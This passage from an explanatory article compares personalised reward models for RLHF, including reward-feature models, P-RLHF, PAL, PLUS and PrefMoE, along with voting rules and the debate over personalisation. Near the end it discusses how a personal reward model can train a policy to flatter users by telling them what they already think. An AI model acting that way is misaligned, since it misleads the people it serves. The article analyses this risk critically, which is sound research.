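For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one label from each rater. But one label isn't enough to estimate a rater's personal weights in a reward-feature model, so in practice a developer has to collect several labels from each rater and accept a looser bound.

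The bound also covers only how closely the training loss matches the actual loss, which could still be high. A second version covers a model chosen by training, and adds a term for how many meaningfully different models training could have chosen. The paper's general limit on that number grows with the number of possible people, prompts and pairs of answers, which is enormous for language. The result is a good argument for recruiting more raters, but nobody could use it to predict a real model's accuracy.

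Conditioning a reward model on the annotator is a waste if all the annotators have the same preferences, because a pooled model can fit those preferences just as well and may need less data.

### Ten labels from a simulated stranger

Barreto and colleagues tested the reward-feature model on simulated people, using about 61,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and a language model with 2 billion parameters. A program measured 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property and always chose the answer with the higher total. The reward-feature model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated people, without seeing the 13 properties. They then fitted it to 500 new simulated people.

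| Labels from each new person | Accuracy on that person's choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model, which needs no labels from the new person, scored 62.6%, higher than the personal model scored with five labels or fewer. Many combinations of tastes can explain a handful of choices, and fitting the model to those choices does little to identify the right one.

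Accuracy also rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. The pooled model got much worse as the simulated people became more varied, but the reward-feature model with at least 32 features barely got worse.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, did badly in the comparison. With ten of a person's earlier choices in the prompt, they predicted the next one about as well as a coin toss. The test was unusual, because the simulated people chose answers by their share of adverbs, which few real people do. When the simulated person chose by helpfulness instead, as scored by GPT-4, Gemini was right 62.0% of the time with ten examples and 63.4% with none. It seems to have ignored the examples and judged the answers by its own standard. Newer models may do better.

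These annotators were simulated and always picked the answer they favoured, but real people sometimes make mistakes. If someone picks their favoured answer only 80% of the time, each choice carries about 0.28 bits of information instead of up to 1, so the model would need roughly three or four times as many labels to learn as much.

In their test closest to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models in place of human annotators, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on another dataset. They kept only pairs on which more than two of these models disagreed with the majority, then held out one model and tried to predict its choices from 50 labels. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each public reward model already averages over many people, so this tests differences between groups rather than individuals.

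Shenfeld and colleagues did test their system with real users. After about ten answers from each person, its responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. Some of that gain could come from responses that most people would like better, so the figure alone doesn't show how much came from fitting the individual.

### Other ways to represent a person

A newcomer with very few labels needs a sensible starting point. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides one with a method called P-RLHF. It represents each person with an embedding, a learned list of numbers that is the sum of a generic embedding shared by everyone and a personal offset. Someone who was not in the training data gets the generic embedding alone. The same idea would suit a reward-feature model. A developer could start each newcomer at the average weights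 and penalise moves away from them, so that the first few labels adjust the pooled answer instead of replacing it.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from everybody's data. The numbers learned for each person are the proportions of the mixture. Two prototypes require only one proportion per person, so a few labels help a lot.

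They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The labels depended on length, and most people preferred longer summaries while a minority preferred shorter ones.

| Model | Labels from each new person | Accuracy, people in training | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-RLHF, personal offsets | None | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-RLHF, five clusters of people | None | 91.1% | 54.6% |
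| PAL, two prototypes | 10 | 92.8% | 91.6% |

All three conditioned models distinguish the two groups when given the annotators' identities. The last column mostly shows the value of ten labels, since P-RLHF had no information about the new people and its generic embedding did no better than an ordinary model. The preferences here also varied in only one way, which is the easiest case for two prototypes.

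A mixture can only represent preferences that lie between those of its prototypes. If one prototype has a length gap like Ana's and the other a gap like Ben's, every mixture gives a gap between −1.39 and 2.20, so someone with a true gap of 4 is assigned at most 2.20. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest learning new prototypes as people arrive.

Barreto and colleagues tested a version of Park and colleagues' (2024) design with several shared layers, which keep training while the newcomers' weights are fitted. Because those layers can change, the guarantee about earlier people no longer holds. This version also did badly in the simulated test. With three layers, it scored 55.4% with ten labels per newcomer and 57.1% with 100, still below the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues built it themselves and suspect it had too many weights to fit.

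Another option is to describe the person in words. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2026) presents PLUS, in which one model writes a short summary of a user's preferences and past conversations, and the reward model reads that summary along with the answer. The two models train together, so the summaries come to include whatever helps predict the user's choices. The reward model was 11–77% more accurate than a standard Bradley–Terry model. Users can also read a summary and object to it, which they can't do with 32 unnamed numbers.

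*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resembles this family but doesn't belong to it. It trained a reward model for robots with four "experts", each of which scores a stretch of behaviour in its own way, and a gate that sets how much each expert counts. The gate's only input is the behaviour, so each stretch still gets one score, whoever the annotator is. If Ana and Ben disagree about the same two clips, PrefMoE has to compromise like any pooled model.

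Using several experts helped when there were many annotators. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of preference pairs constant and drew them from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. With 10 people, robots trained on PrefMoE's scores did about as well as robots trained on a single-expert version's. With 100 people, the robots averaged 84.3 on the walking and running tasks with PrefMoE and 77.4 with the single-expert version. Almost all of that difference came from the single-expert version getting worse as the number of annotators grew.

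Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts capture different people's criteria, but resistance to noise would also explain it. When they flipped labels at random, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for each additional 10% flipped, while the single-expert version lost 6.8, and random flips don't reflect anyone's criteria. The researchers measured how well the robots performed the tasks, not how well the model predicted each annotator's preferences, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

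Existing preference data may understate what all these methods can do. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues found that PAL beat earlier models even with one prototype, which assumes that everyone has the same taste. They attribute this to the strict instructions given to annotators, which make the labels reflect the instructions instead of the annotators' own tastes. Personalisation can add little when the instructions have already removed most of the disagreement.

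### One policy for everyone still needs a vote

Separate scores put off the collective choice but don't always avoid it. A chatbot can write Ana a short answer and Ben a long one, but a printed leaflet about cold medicine has only one length, and a robot in a shared kitchen can behave only one way at a time. Even a chatbot needs a default for users who haven't logged in.

A developer with a conditioned model can make that choice by predicting how each person would rank the available answers, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. Pooling the labels learns and combines the preferences in one step, which can produce the opposite result. In the earlier example, Ana supplied 80% of the labels and nine people with Ben's tastes supplied the rest. Pooling favours the short answer, but a vote among the ten people favours the long answer by nine to one.

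Voting on fitted preferences has two other advantages. Each predicted ballot can cover every pair of answers, including those the person never judged, so it no longer matters how often each pair appeared in the data. The developer can also choose the voting rule. In the earlier case with five people and three outputs, the choice is between the Borda winner, B, and the majority winner, A. Another developer might skip the vote and maximise the worst-off person's reward. In pooled training, the loss function determines how preferences are combined, often without anybody noticing.

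Averaging the fitted scores is a different rule from voting. In a reward-feature model, it is the same as averaging people's weights. Ana and Ben tie if each has one vote, but averaging favours the short answer because Ana's scores for the two answers are further apart than Ben's.

The ballots are only predictions, though. If the model starts everyone at the average, the predicted ballot of someone who has supplied only three labels will look much like the average person's, and will add a vote for whatever the average already favoured. Someone like Cara, whose main concern isn't among the features, gets a ballot based on other things. And if the annotators are there to decide how the model should behave, a prediction of their votes may not count as their decision.

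### The argument over personalisation

Gârbacea (2026) makes the strongest recent case for abandoning the single score in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She argues that averaged preferences describe a user who doesn't exist. People in the minority on one question may be in the minority on several, and a single model then fails them on all of these.

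Siding with the majority on every question can still leave most people partly dissatisfied. Suppose 60% of people take the majority side on each of three independent questions, such as formality, detail and directness. A model that always sides with the majority then matches all three preferences for only about 22% of people (0.6³). The other 78% would prefer something different on at least one question.

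In the simulated test above, new people with only a few labels were worse off with a personal model than with the pooled one. Gârbacea therefore goes too far in calling personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. A good starting point for the personal model may fix this, but it has to be built and tested.

Gârbacea also answers objections to her view, including the objection that nobody will supply enough labels. She replies that methods exist for learning from a few examples, and that a system can choose its questions well. Shenfeld and colleagues do this by asking about the pair for which the plausible values of a person's weights disagree most, and report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. This is a fair answer for stable tastes, such as a preferred length. But preferences also change with mood, urgency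 and the task at hand, and ten comparisons made on a quiet afternoon may be a poor guide to what the same person wants in an emergency. Gârbacea accepts this and calls for better models of preference. Those are needed, but they would require more data from each person, so the original objection about labels remains.

Privacy is harder because a record of someone's preferences can reveal their politics, health or finances even if they never mentioned them. Gârbacea proposes collecting less data, letting people see, correct and delete their profiles, and using techniques such as federated learning, in which the raw data stays on the user's device. A reward-feature model suits this fairly well. A newcomer's weights are a short list of numbers that a device could fit and store locally, and deleting the list removes the newcomer completely. But removing the influence of the people whose labels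 trained the shared features would mean training the network again. A written summary is easier for its subject to check than a list of weights, but it is also easier for anyone who steals it to understand.

A personal reward model can also encourage flattery, because it learns what a person chooses, and many people choose answers that agree with them. The better the model fits, the more it rewards the policy for telling people what they already think. Barreto and colleagues raise this risk and suggest that the language model can act as a safeguard. If it writes several answers that are all accurate and the personal score only picks among them, personalisation mostly affects style. But this safeguard depends on the answers being accurate, and it doesn't cover a policy trained directly on the personal score, which would learn to write the flattering answer.

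Gârbacea replies that a system could be required to show people a range of views, and that many people would rather not live in a bubble, a preference that a model could learn. But comparisons between two answers are a poor way to learn it, because someone who generally wants to be challenged may still pick the agreeable answer every time, and the label records only the pick. She also argues that pooled models do harm by making everyone sound alike, and cites a finding that essays on contested questions were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral after their writers had used language models heavily. That is a good reason not to treat pooled models as harmless, but it doesn't make personal models less flattering.

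The last objection is that some norms should apply to everyone. If each user has a different model, it is hard to say what the system's standards are or to hold anybody responsible for them. Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can vary freely, and sensitive topics can vary with safeguards. The standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to other people stay the same for everyone.

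A developer could build this into a reward-feature model by adding fixed features for accuracy and safety, which Barreto and colleagues say should be easy. But a user's other preferences can still outweigh those features. If a safety warning is worth 5 points to everybody and one user's taste for brevity is worth 6, the short answer without the warning scores higher. To prevent this, the developer has to remove unacceptable answers before applying anyone's personal score.

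Somebody also has to decide which choices are personal and which are collective, and that division doesn't always match the one between style and substance. For example, shortening an answer about cold medicine can remove the warning about alcohol. Ana may still want the short version, but whether she should get it is a question about everyone's medicine advice and can't be determined from her own weights. Gârbacea would settle such questions through open deliberation that people can contest, so her proposal still needs collective decisions, though on fewer questions.
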